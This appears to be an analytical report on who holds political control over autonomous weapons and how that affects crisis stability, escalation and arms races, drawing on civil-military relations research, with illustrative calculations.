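# Civilian Political Control over Autonomous Weapons and Its Effect on Strategic Stability

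## Who decides, what an autonomous weapon is, and what strategic stability means

Civilian political control is the authority of elected leaders, and of the civilian officials who answer to them, over the use of force. Most democracies write it into their laws, so that politicians decide whether soldiers fight, where, and within what limits. Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets on their own after a person has switched them on, complicate that arrangement. Decisions about how a state builds, fields and uses them could fall to politicians, officers, the contractors who write the software and, to some degree, the software itself. Who decides may also affect peace between rival states, because a weapon that reacts within seconds can cause an incident before any politician has heard of it.

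### Politicians, officials and officers

Elected leaders are the presidents, prime ministers and legislators whom voters can remove. Appointed civilian officials, such as the US secretary of defense and the under secretaries, get their power from elected leaders. Military officers command the forces, advise the civilians, and normally keep their posts when the government changes. In a parliamentary system the first two groups overlap, since the defence minister usually sits in parliament.

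Elected and appointed civilians can have different interests, though people often treat them as one group. A current example is the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command needs legislation from Congress, that a four-star officer will run it, and that the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress passes no law, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." An appointed civilian could then partly establish the command without Congress. That would still be civilian control, but elected legislators would have less say.

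Human control, unlike political control, requires only that some person controls the weapon, and that person can be a soldier. Suppose a frigate captain near a disputed reef sends an armed drone against another state's patrol boat. A pilot steers the drone, watches the boat on a screen and fires. The drone is under human control throughout. But the captain has no orders that cover the case, and nobody in the capital knows the boat is there, so there is no political control over the shot.

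Political control can also be tight when no person chooses the particular target. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, listens for enemy radars and dives on one that matches its stored library of signals. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari uses it to show how people and machine divide the work. People decide in advance that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be, and the weapon finds and picks the individual radar. A defence minister could limit approval for such an attack to one area and one night.

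Most official policy on autonomy concerns human control. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A colonel can meet that standard without a civilian taking part in the decision.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

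Under the same directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. AI is not part of the definition, and some of the weapons it covers are decades old. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, both fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

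A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or the "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Whether a missile is semi-autonomous can therefore depend on how people use it. The same missile is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at one tank, but autonomous when the operator sends it to circle over a valley and attack whatever tanks it finds there.

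A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. The person who approves a proposal makes the decision, at least formally, and then passes the target to a weapon that may or may not be autonomous.

In 2026 this boundary is far from clear, partly because of the term "specific target group." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the operator selected the group but the machines would have to decide which tanks were ever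 in it.

Diplomats in Geneva have struggled with the same phrase. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, adopted a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. An automatic UN transcript records the chair's understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks within it, the system counts as autonomous. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This reading helps with the cases of the valley and the missile but does not settle the case of the scattered tanks.

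The definition is harder to apply to networks. The Geneva text covers "one or more weapons and technological components operating together", while earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated." In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari thinks the change matters more than the chair acknowledged. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can differ from one strike to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor or an analysis program part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might send data to one. Analysts at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had judged that an earlier draft would exclude decision-support systems, although some participants wanted to include them.

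The definition is also disputed in the United States. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new definition should include the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there. Horowitz and Kahn argue that decision-support systems are not weapon systems, and that a yes-or-no label hides differences in the degree of autonomy. They also attribute part of the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons," and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems."

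These two positions are closer than they look. As long as a person actually chooses each target, the software is decision support. Once it passes targets to a drone without anyone choosing them, the software and the weapon together meet the directive's existing test. The disagreement matters because the directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so software classified as decision support avoids the senior review that a comparable munition would face. The label is also a poor guide to harm. HCSS's *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that decision support may fall outside the category because humans remain in charge, yet still lead to many more civilian deaths.

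A treaty will not set the boundary soon. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the convention's member states failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Strategic stability and escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for a decisive advantage. Many writers apply the term only to nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, defines it as the ability of states to go through crises without escalating to nuclear use, but acknowledges that there are many competing definitions. The broader definition suits autonomous weapons better because most of them carry conventional warheads, and a war between nuclear powers could well begin with conventional fighting.

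Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), divide strategic stability into its two usual parts. One of them, crisis stability, concerns the danger that one side strikes first because it fears what will happen if it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values peace at 0, a war that it starts at −40, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at −100. If it believes the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected value of −100p, so striking first looks better once p passes 0.4. If the enemy then acquires drone swarms that could destroy most of the government's missile launchers in the first hour, and the value of being struck first drops to −200, the threshold falls to 0.2. Neither side has become more aggressive, but a weaker suspicion is now enough to start the war, and each side knows that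 the other can make the same calculation.

Arms-race stability develops over years. It is weak when one state has reason to seek a breakthrough and its rival has reason to respond. Klare and Liang describe a hypothetical case in which one power demonstrates that its swarms can find and destroy mobile missile launchers, and a rival that depends on such launchers responds by putting more warheads on missiles it can fire on warning of an attack. An arms race can weaken crisis stability in this way, because the rival's response would leave both sides with less time in the next crisis.

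Escalation, a rise in the level or scope of violence, comes in three forms. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly raises the violence, for example by ordering strikes on ports to break a blockade. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that nobody expected to escalate the conflict. A state might bomb an enemy's conventional command network without realising that the network also carries nuclear orders, and the enemy might mistake the raid for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible authority intended, for example when a software fault sends an autonomous drone into a missile launcher.

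Arceneaux separates nuclear accidents from unauthorised use, in which a commander fires without political permission, perhaps to avoid being overrun. This report counts both as accidental escalation because no responsible authority intended either. They need different remedies, however, because a person is in full control of the weapon in an unauthorised launch, so a rule requiring human control would not prevent it.

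### Six decisions and who normally takes them

Control over a weapon means control over several decisions, made by different people at different times. The six that matter are the decisions to develop the weapon, field it, use it in an operation, set its limits, engage a particular target, and stop.

In the United States, the ordinary chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as cyber. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer, advises and passes on orders but commands no combat forces. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip forces.

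Germany gives parliament a much larger role. The defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes over if the country formally enters a state of defence. Under a 1994 Constitutional Court ruling, fleshed out by a 2005 law, the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces into armed operations abroad. In an emergency, the government may send them first and seek consent afterwards.

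| Decision | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Congress votes the money; two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approve new autonomous designs outside a few exempt classes | The defence ministry picks projects; the Bundestag votes the budget, and its budget committee votes on large contracts |
| Field | The same kind of panel approves again, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief | The defence ministry and the agencies under it |
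| Use in an operation | The president orders the operation, sometimes with a vote of Congress; commanders choose the weapons | The cabinet proposes and the Bundestag consents; commanders choose the weapons |
| Set limits | The secretary of defense approves the basic rules of engagement; the president or commanders may tighten them | The Bundestag's mandate fixes the task, area, duration and maximum number of troops; the ministry settles the rules of engagement, often with allies |
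| Engage a target | Officers and operators, unless a superior has reserved the strike | Officers and operators |
| Stop | The president or secretary can end an operation, and Congress can cut off funds; commanders and operators can halt an attack | The government can end an operation, and the Bundestag can withdraw its consent; commanders and operators can halt an attack |

Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where and against what a force may fire. In NATO's targeting process, politicians normally act at the start and officers at the end. As Sari describes it in the Lieber Institute article, political guidance first determines which sets of targets planners may consider. Staffs then find candidates, check the intelligence and confirm that each one is lawful, and operators identify the target again just before they fire.

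In both countries, elected leaders do not ordinarily decide whether a given attack will use an autonomous weapon or another kind. German armed forces guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal systems that operate without meaningful human oversight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. However, either an officer or a minister can provide that oversight.

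An autonomous weapon also changes how much each decision in the table matters. With a rifle or a guided bomb, a person takes the fifth decision at the moment of attack and can still refuse. With a Harpy, that person has no say after launch, and all that remains of the fifth decision is somebody's earlier approval of the area, the hours and the class of target. A politician who wants to influence what such a weapon hits has to use the limits or the power to stop, which works only while an order can still reach the weapon.

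## Should elected officials hold the decision?

The simplest argument for civilian political control is that voters can remove the people who exercise it. A president who sends armed drones into a war that goes badly may lose the next election, but voters can't remove the colonel who planned the attack or the company that wrote the software. This argument doesn't require politicians to be wise. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn make the point in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University assigns to new generals and admirals. They write that civilians decide because the Constitution and the laws give them the authority, and that they keep it "even when they are wrong in the choices they make."

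Feaver says elected officials have a "right to be wrong", which covers only lawful orders. Officers must refuse illegal orders and object candidly to bad ideas before the decision. After that they must obey, even if they think the order foolish or immoral, and it is up to voters to punish the mistake. This is a heavy burden for soldiers, who may die because of the mistake long before an election. Feaver (2025) acknowledges in *Right or Wrong?* that the norm strains military professionalism.

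Another argument for giving elected officials the decision comes from the purpose of war. *The Trouble with Strategy* (Betts, 2001) cites the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who defined strategy as "the use of an engagement for the purpose of the war." If war is an instrument of policy, someone has to judge whether a military success serves the policy. Suppose a navy's drones can sink every patrol boat around a disputed reef, but doing so would bring the enemy's ally into the war. An officer can estimate how many boats the drones will hit, but military training gives no special insight into whether the reef is worth a wider war, because that depends on what the country wants.

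Voters can hold elected officials accountable only if they can find out what happened. Anisha Mohammed, in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, argues that as targeting becomes more technical and secret, legislators, courts and the public find it harder to assess how a government chooses targets. Voters may also prefer to leave the decision to the generals. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, reports that 61 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military in 2024, far more than in Congress or the presidency, and that the public seems to have become more willing to defer to officers on the use of force. This deference is a problem for the argument from legitimacy but probably doesn't defeat it, because an elected leader can follow the generals' advice and still answer for the result.

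### Huntington's division of labour and Cohen's questions

Even people who accept all this disagree about how much military detail politicians should decide. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a fairly clear division in which civilians decide whether to fight, whom to fight and what to buy, and officers decide how to fight. In exchange for this autonomy, the military stays out of politics. American officers still learn this as the normal arrangement. The sociologist Morris Janowitz disagreed early on. According to Brooks, he thought military decisions were inherently political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together.

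Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) uses historical cases to argue against Huntington's division. Cohen studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who constantly questioned their generals and sometimes overruled them. According to the National Defense University's summary, he argues that presidents and prime ministers commonly intervened at crucial points in successful wars. His cases are all famous successes, so we can't learn from them how many leaders intervened and lost, but they do show that a country can win without Huntington's division.

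Autonomous weapons make that division harder to apply. The Harpy, for example, has a setting that determines how closely a signal must match its library. With a looser setting, the weapon finds more enemy radars but is more likely to dive on a neutral ship. The setting therefore also determines how much risk of a wider war the state will accept, which is a matter of policy, but under Huntington's scheme officers would claim it because it looks technical. Cohen's approach seems to fit better. A minister should ask what is likely to happen at different settings and who picked the current one, but needn't choose the number.

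The timing of decisions also causes trouble. Feaver and Kohn observe that civilians like to decide as late as possible, to keep the president's options open, while officers want a clear decision early so they can plan. A late decision is less useful with a weapon whose limits are set before launch. If the minister has not decided by then, the weapon flies with whatever settings an officer or an engineer gave it.

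### The principal-agent model

Huntington trusted professionalism to keep officers obedient. Feaver's *Armed Servants* instead borrows from economics the idea of a principal who gives a task to an agent but cannot watch everything the agent does. The principal is the civilian executive and the agent is the military. In this theory, whether officers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. Feaver calls disobedience "shirking", even when the officer is working hard at something the civilians did not ask for.

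Let *b* be what a subordinate gains by departing from instructions, *p* the chance of detection, and *c* the penalty. The subordinate departs from instructions when

*b* > *p* × *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister forbids drone flights within 20 kilometres of a border. A commander thinks closer flights would protect his troops, and values each one at 10. The penalty for a forbidden flight is losing his command, which he values at 50. If the ministry rarely checks flight records, and his chance *p* of being penalised is 0.1, the expected penalty is 5, so he sends the drone. Better checks would deter him if they raised *p* above 0.2, because the expected penalty would then exceed 10. The minister could also deter him by leaving *p* at 0.1 and raising the penalty above 100.

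Civilians must also be willing to punish the violations they detect. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two cases in which they see little doubt that the officer was insubordinate. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but General Colin Powell kept his post after he helped block President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. If the commander in the example expects the minister to punish only half the violations detected, his expected penalty falls from 15 to 7.5, and he sends the drone again. Closer supervision might not solve the problem either. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, judges that direct oversight of the American armed services has a mixed record at best.

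An autonomous drone has no career to lose, so penalties don't deter it, and it gains nothing by crossing the line. If it crosses, the cause is a fault, a situation its designers didn't foresee, or a setting that somebody chose. The incentive to depart from instructions now lies with the people who configure the drone, such as the officer who loads the map, the programme manager who needs the system to pass its trials, or the contractor whose engineers write the updates.

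Violations then become harder for the minister to deter. Suppose the operation involves 20 flights and the chance of discovery, *p*, is 0.3. A commander who decides on each flight separately compares a gain of 10 with an expected penalty of 15, and complies every time. Whoever sets the boundary in the software decides once for all 20 flights, so the gain is 200, and a penalty of 50 is too small to deter that person even if discovery is certain. The minister would presumably punish 20 violations more harshly than one, but can end a person's career only once, however many violations there are. It would be safer to require more than one person to approve any change to the setting.

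Civilian officials can inspect a drone's software before take-off, which they cannot do with a pilot's intentions. They can check a setting and compare the installed software with the version they approved. Control therefore depends less on punishment and more on inspection before launch and a record of who changed what. This assumes that the officials have staff who understand the software. Having an operator watch a screen does not replace these checks, because an operator who has full control over the drone but trusts the map on the screen still relies on the border an engineer entered.

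### Whether civilians are more cautious

The American evidence gives little support to the idea that politicians are more reluctant than soldiers to use force, though many people assume this and so hope that civilian control will also prevent wars. Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* examined twenty American decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, including those over Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. It found that military chiefs were seldom more eager than civilians to intervene, but tended to want more force once the fighting had begun. In *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989), the future general David Petraeus looked at cases after 1973 and concluded that the military had been neither the most warlike nor the most influential participant in the decisions, though he did not think senior officers were doves.

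Surveys show a similar pattern. In the late 1990s, Feaver and Christopher Gelpi questioned mid-career officers selected for promotion, prominent civilians, and the general public. They report in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (2013) that civilian elites who had never served were five times as likely as the officers to call humanitarian needs abroad a "very important" use of the military. These civilians were also far more likely to want force applied gradually and under constraints, while officers preferred to use it rarely and decisively.

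These opinions seem to affect policy. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, studied US international disputes from 1816 to 1992. When more members of Congress and the executive branch were veterans, the country was less likely to start a militarized dispute, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. This suggests that civilian leaders' experience matters, but it doesn't show that officers should decide, since the veterans in the study held civilian office. The pattern is also only a tendency. The Ashbrook Center's *Soldier's Voice* points out that most of the policymakers who took the United States into Vietnam had served in the Second World War.

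The evidence that American officers are cautious comes from officers who work under strong civilian control and know that a botched war could end their careers. They might behave differently without that supervision. Sechser (2004) tested this in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* by comparing countries, and found that states under military governance were significantly more prone to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. Sechser suggests that civilian oversight could be what makes American officers cautious. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their caution as a reason to remove that oversight.

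In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks asked whether it matters more that a ruler is a soldier or that nobody can restrain him. She sorted dictatorships into four types and compared how often each type started militarized disputes.

| | Other members of the regime can punish the leader | Nobody can effectively punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian regime | Machine | Boss |
| Military regime | Junta | Strongman |

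Weeks expected strongmen to be the most belligerent, closely followed by bosses, then juntas, and finally machines. This ranking implies that a boss, who is an unconstrained civilian, would be more dangerous than a general in a junta, who answers to other generals. Machines and juntas both constrain their leaders, but Weeks expected machines to be more peaceful because civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than officers are.

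Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, doubts that military rule makes states more belligerent. Contested borders cause wars, and they also require countries to keep large armies, which are well placed to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that states with contested borders start a dispute in 10 percent of years and other states in 2 percent, whoever governs them. If 80 percent of military regimes but only 20 percent of civilian ones have contested borders, military regimes will start disputes in 8.4 percent of years and civilian regimes in 3.6 percent, even though military rule has no effect.

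When Kim accounted for territorial rivalries among dictatorships, the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappeared across several measures of conflict. Before that adjustment, military regimes had looked aggressive only in disputes over territory, as his explanation would predict. Dictatorships under a single dominant civilian were the most belligerent regimes. Kim also notes that combat experience may matter more than military service itself. Among more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004, those who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts.

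Kim's result weakens Sechser's, because comparing military and civilian governments may partly mean comparing dangerous neighbourhoods with safe ones. It leaves Weeks's point about constraints largely intact. If civilian control prevents wars, it probably does so because someone can stop or punish the leader. Whether the leader is a civilian seems to matter less. These findings are about dictatorships, and applying them to democracies takes some guesswork. But a prime minister who needs parliament's consent for a drone campaign looks more like the head of a machine, while a president who can order one alone and dismiss anyone who objects has some of the freedom of a boss.

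### Expertise, micromanagement and elections

Few politicians have planned an air campaign, and fewer could explain how an image classifier works. Officers know more about war, which is a reason to be wary of letting politicians overrule them, but officers often disagree with one another. In 2006, when President George W. Bush was considering whether to send more troops to Iraq, distinguished officers advised him both for and against it, so he could not choose between them on expertise alone. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Cohen gives the example, repeated by the Ashbrook Center, of General George Marshall, who opposed sending arms to Britain in 1940. And experience of command doesn't make someone an expert on software, so with autonomous weapons an officer may need to ask almost as many questions as a minister.

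Many American officers see Vietnam as the standard warning against political interference. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers met over lunch on Tuesdays and picked targets in North Vietnam for the coming days. Critics say this slowed the bombing and gave the enemy time to adapt. But Johnson had a serious reason to keep control. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 after American-led forces advanced towards China's border, and he did not want to provoke China again. A buffer zone along the border served that purpose. It is less clear that he needed to choose among bridges far outside it. Ministers cannot pick each target for a weapon that finds its own, but they can limit where it may attack, as the buffer zone did.

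Politicians also want to win elections, and some may start, prolong or abandon a war for that reason. But officers have their own interests too. Feaver and Kohn say that officers sometimes sincerely believe that what is good for their service is good for the country. Military rule doesn't remove the temptation to fight for domestic gain either. Political scientists Brian Lai and Dan Slater, whose work Kim reviews, argue that military dictators start conflicts because their hold on power is weak and a foreign enemy rallies support. Weeks doubts that such domestic crises happen often enough to explain much. In democracies, elections can also encourage restraint. Brooks reports that most American polls over the past decade showed little public tolerance for long wars.

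### Obedient machines

A more serious worry is that civilian control could give a leader too much power. A leader whose autonomous weapons carried out every order would not need the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup soon collapsed.

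A leader who needs fewer people to carry out an unlawful order faces fewer possible refusals. Suppose the order needs 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 20 drone operators can do the same job, and they decide in the same way, the chance is about 82 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers influence one another and a single refusal seldom stops an operation.

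Dictators have long faced a related problem. As Kim explains, any army strong enough to defend a regime is also strong enough to overthrow it. Rulers who protect themselves by promoting loyalists or setting up rival units weaken their army. Reliable autonomous forces could spare them the choice between an effective army and safety from a coup.

Human control and political control can conflict. Requiring a person to approve each attack gives that person a chance to refuse an unlawful order. Removing the operator may tighten the president's control over the weapon, but it also removes one of the few people who could refuse. Even with operators in place, this protection is limited. Feaver and Kohn insist that officers may refuse only illegal orders. When an order's legality is in doubt, officers depend on military and government lawyers. Brooks reports that in the first two months of his second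 term, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, among others.

Brooks also thinks the traditional focus on soldiers is out of date. In 2025 a small team under Elon Musk took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems within weeks, with the president's backing and some help from AI tools. Brooks considers this an effective form of coercion, and it required no troops. So a law that kept soldiers in charge of armed drones would leave some of the danger in place.

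None of this justifies giving the decision to officers instead. A general with obedient machines could also seize power, and a contractor with secret access to the software might be able to help. Programming weapons to reject unlawful orders would not be enough either. Someone would have to define "unlawful" in advance, and if a company did this, it would hold a veto that voters had not given it.

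A better answer is to divide the authority among civilians. In a 2022 open letter, former defense secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs say that all three branches of the US government share civilian control. Congress could require its own consent before a president used autonomous weapons inside the country, and courts could review the order. A law could also require a different person to authorize each armed machine used at home. This requirement would slow the machines down, but a government seldom needs to act against its own citizens as fast as it must against incoming missiles.

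## Time to decide and unintended escalation

If a politician had to approve every shot at incoming missiles, defenders would usually be unable to fire in time. Many researchers think this time pressure endangers strategic stability. They broadly argue that faster weapons leave less time to respond, so leaders delegate authority in advance to officers or software. In their view, rival systems then react to each other, and one of them uses force before anyone with political authority has judged whether it should. There is good evidence that response times are shrinking, but much weaker evidence that wars will start this way.

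### The time budget

A subtraction gives the time that leaders have:

time left to decide = warning time − (detection + assessment + consultation + transmission)

Warning time runs from the moment sensors could first pick up an attack until the attack arrives. Detection is the time the sensors take to notice it, and assessment is the time people or software need to work out what it is. Consultation means reaching a political leader and explaining the situation, and transmission means getting the order back to the forces.

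Suppose, with invented numbers, that armed drones head for a frigate near a disputed reef from 20 kilometres away, at 200 kilometres an hour. They will arrive in six minutes. The crew needs one minute to detect them and two to identify them. Consulting the defence minister takes three minutes and sending the order back takes one. The time left is

6 − (1 + 2 + 3 + 1) = −1 minute,

so the minister cannot decide whether the ship should fire. The captain can, because without consultation and transmission there are still three minutes left. If a missile covers the same distance in one minute, even the captain has no time, and only an automatic defence can save the ship. Political control therefore disappears well before human control does, and a rule that keeps a person in charge of the ship's guns won't bring it back.

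Nuclear powers have faced short decision times for decades. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, put the flight time of ballistic missiles at 10 to 30 minutes, compared with several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. They expect rival drone swarms patrolling close to each other to have to react within a split second.

A government can gain time without new technology, because warning time depends partly on where its forces are. A frigate 100 kilometres from the drones would have 30 minutes of warning. Civilian officials can decide before a crisis to keep ships farther back, though that may mean giving up the reef.

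### Handing over authority in advance

If the frigate has to stay near the reef, the minister can let the captain or the ship's software fire without asking. This is predelegation, permission to use force that a superior gives in advance under stated conditions. States already rely on it for close defence, as with Patriot batteries and ships' guns, sometimes with tragic results. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

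It is less certain that states will extend such permission to weapons that attack. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. Work was an appointed civilian, so competition may push civilians as well as officers towards delegation, though his warning isn't evidence that governments have already given in to that pressure.

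The most dangerous form of delegation would involve nuclear weapons. Horowitz, citing his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, suggests that governments may come to fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision. They might then predelegate nuclear use, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles before the enemy's have landed. They might even consider automating retaliation, which *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses as a way to make nuclear threats more effective. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI is different because people under this pressure may also hand their judgement to an algorithm.

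Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Leaders don't like to limit their own options when a conflict might escalate. War plans already allow for nuclear decisions under stress during a conventional defeat, so a fast defeat is a harder version of a familiar problem. And a government that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take risks for the sake of speed. Horowitz therefore expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to take such risks, but he considers this an open empirical question.

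These replies seem fairly strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for the frigate. A president who would never delegate a nuclear launch may be willing to let ships defend themselves, and one of those ships could start a war between nuclear powers.

### When opposing systems meet

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms deployed close together in a severe crisis. Each side's software must respond to signs of attack almost instantly, because the side that waits may lose its drones. One swarm's software could mistake sun glint for a rocket flame and counter-attack. The other swarm would respond, and both governments would then learn of a battle that neither ordered. Neither side could have rehearsed this exchange, because a navy can test its drones only against a guess at the enemy's software, which is secret and may have changed recently.

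Commercial algorithms have run out of control together, producing results that their owners did not want. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a collapse in US share prices, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No one knows how often armed drones would interact in this way. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A minister could insist on such a delay, but the navy would then have to accept losing some drones, and perhaps the first exchange.

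No authority can halt two hostile navies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, but each navy can restrain its own machines. In a war game run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated (Breaking Defense, 2024).

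Restraint also has to be visible to the other side. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird considers a government that slows its operations to make room for negotiations. If the enemy's drones were programmed to exploit every tactical opening, they might respond to the lull by attacking harder.

A clash of this kind could happen without a malfunction. The escalation is accidental if the drones fire because of sun glint, but inadvertent if they fire exactly as their commander configured them, at a boat that the rival believes is in its own waters. Better testing would not have prevented the second case. Somebody needed to know how the rival would react and set the drones' limits accordingly, which is a political judgement.

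### How small risks add up

Rival systems may meet many times during a long crisis, so even rare errors matter. Let *p* be the chance that one encounter leads to an unintended engagement, and *n* the number of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unintended engagement is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each encounter independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing unintended escalation, the chance of at least one escalation in 1,000 encounters is about 63 percent. Two sides that meet twenty times a day would reach 1,000 encounters in 50 days. The figure falls to about 10 percent if engineers make the software ten times more reliable, or if a minister orders a tenth as many patrols. Civilian officials who know nothing about software can therefore reduce the risk considerably, as long as they control how often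 the two sides meet.

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* for rival armed swarms, and peacetime patrols would give a poor estimate because both sides behave differently in a crisis.

The formula also assumes that errors in different encounters are independent. Shared software breaks this assumption because drones running the same program, unlike different pilots, have the same faults, and a single update can introduce a new fault into all of them. Altmann and Sauer point out that software is easy to copy or steal, so the same fault could even appear on both sides.

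Suppose, as an extreme case, that an update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making every drone fire in every encounter, and that otherwise nothing ever goes wrong. The chance of an error in any single encounter is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one unintended engagement over 1,000 encounters is 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent when errors are independent. An incident would be much more severe, however, because every drone that meets the enemy would fire. The chance of ten or more unintended engagements rises from less than one in a million with independent errors to one in a thousand with the shared fault.

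A government can apologise for one stray shot, but it would have trouble persuading a rival that hundreds of attacks on the same morning were a mistake. Real faults probably lie between these extremes. For example, a program might misidentify targets only when the sun is low, so that a whole line of patrols fails at dawn.

An unintended engagement need not lead to war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have raised tensions between countries many times. This record is reassuring, but people made the decisions after those accidents, and they usually had time to find out what had happened. The record would probably be worse with faster weapons, but this is an inference. It is most plausible where the machines would keep fighting while politicians were still finding out what had happened.

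### The RAND war game

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used a war game to explore whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the report's first author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In an imagined future, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The players varied how much autonomy they gave their systems, partly to signal resolve.

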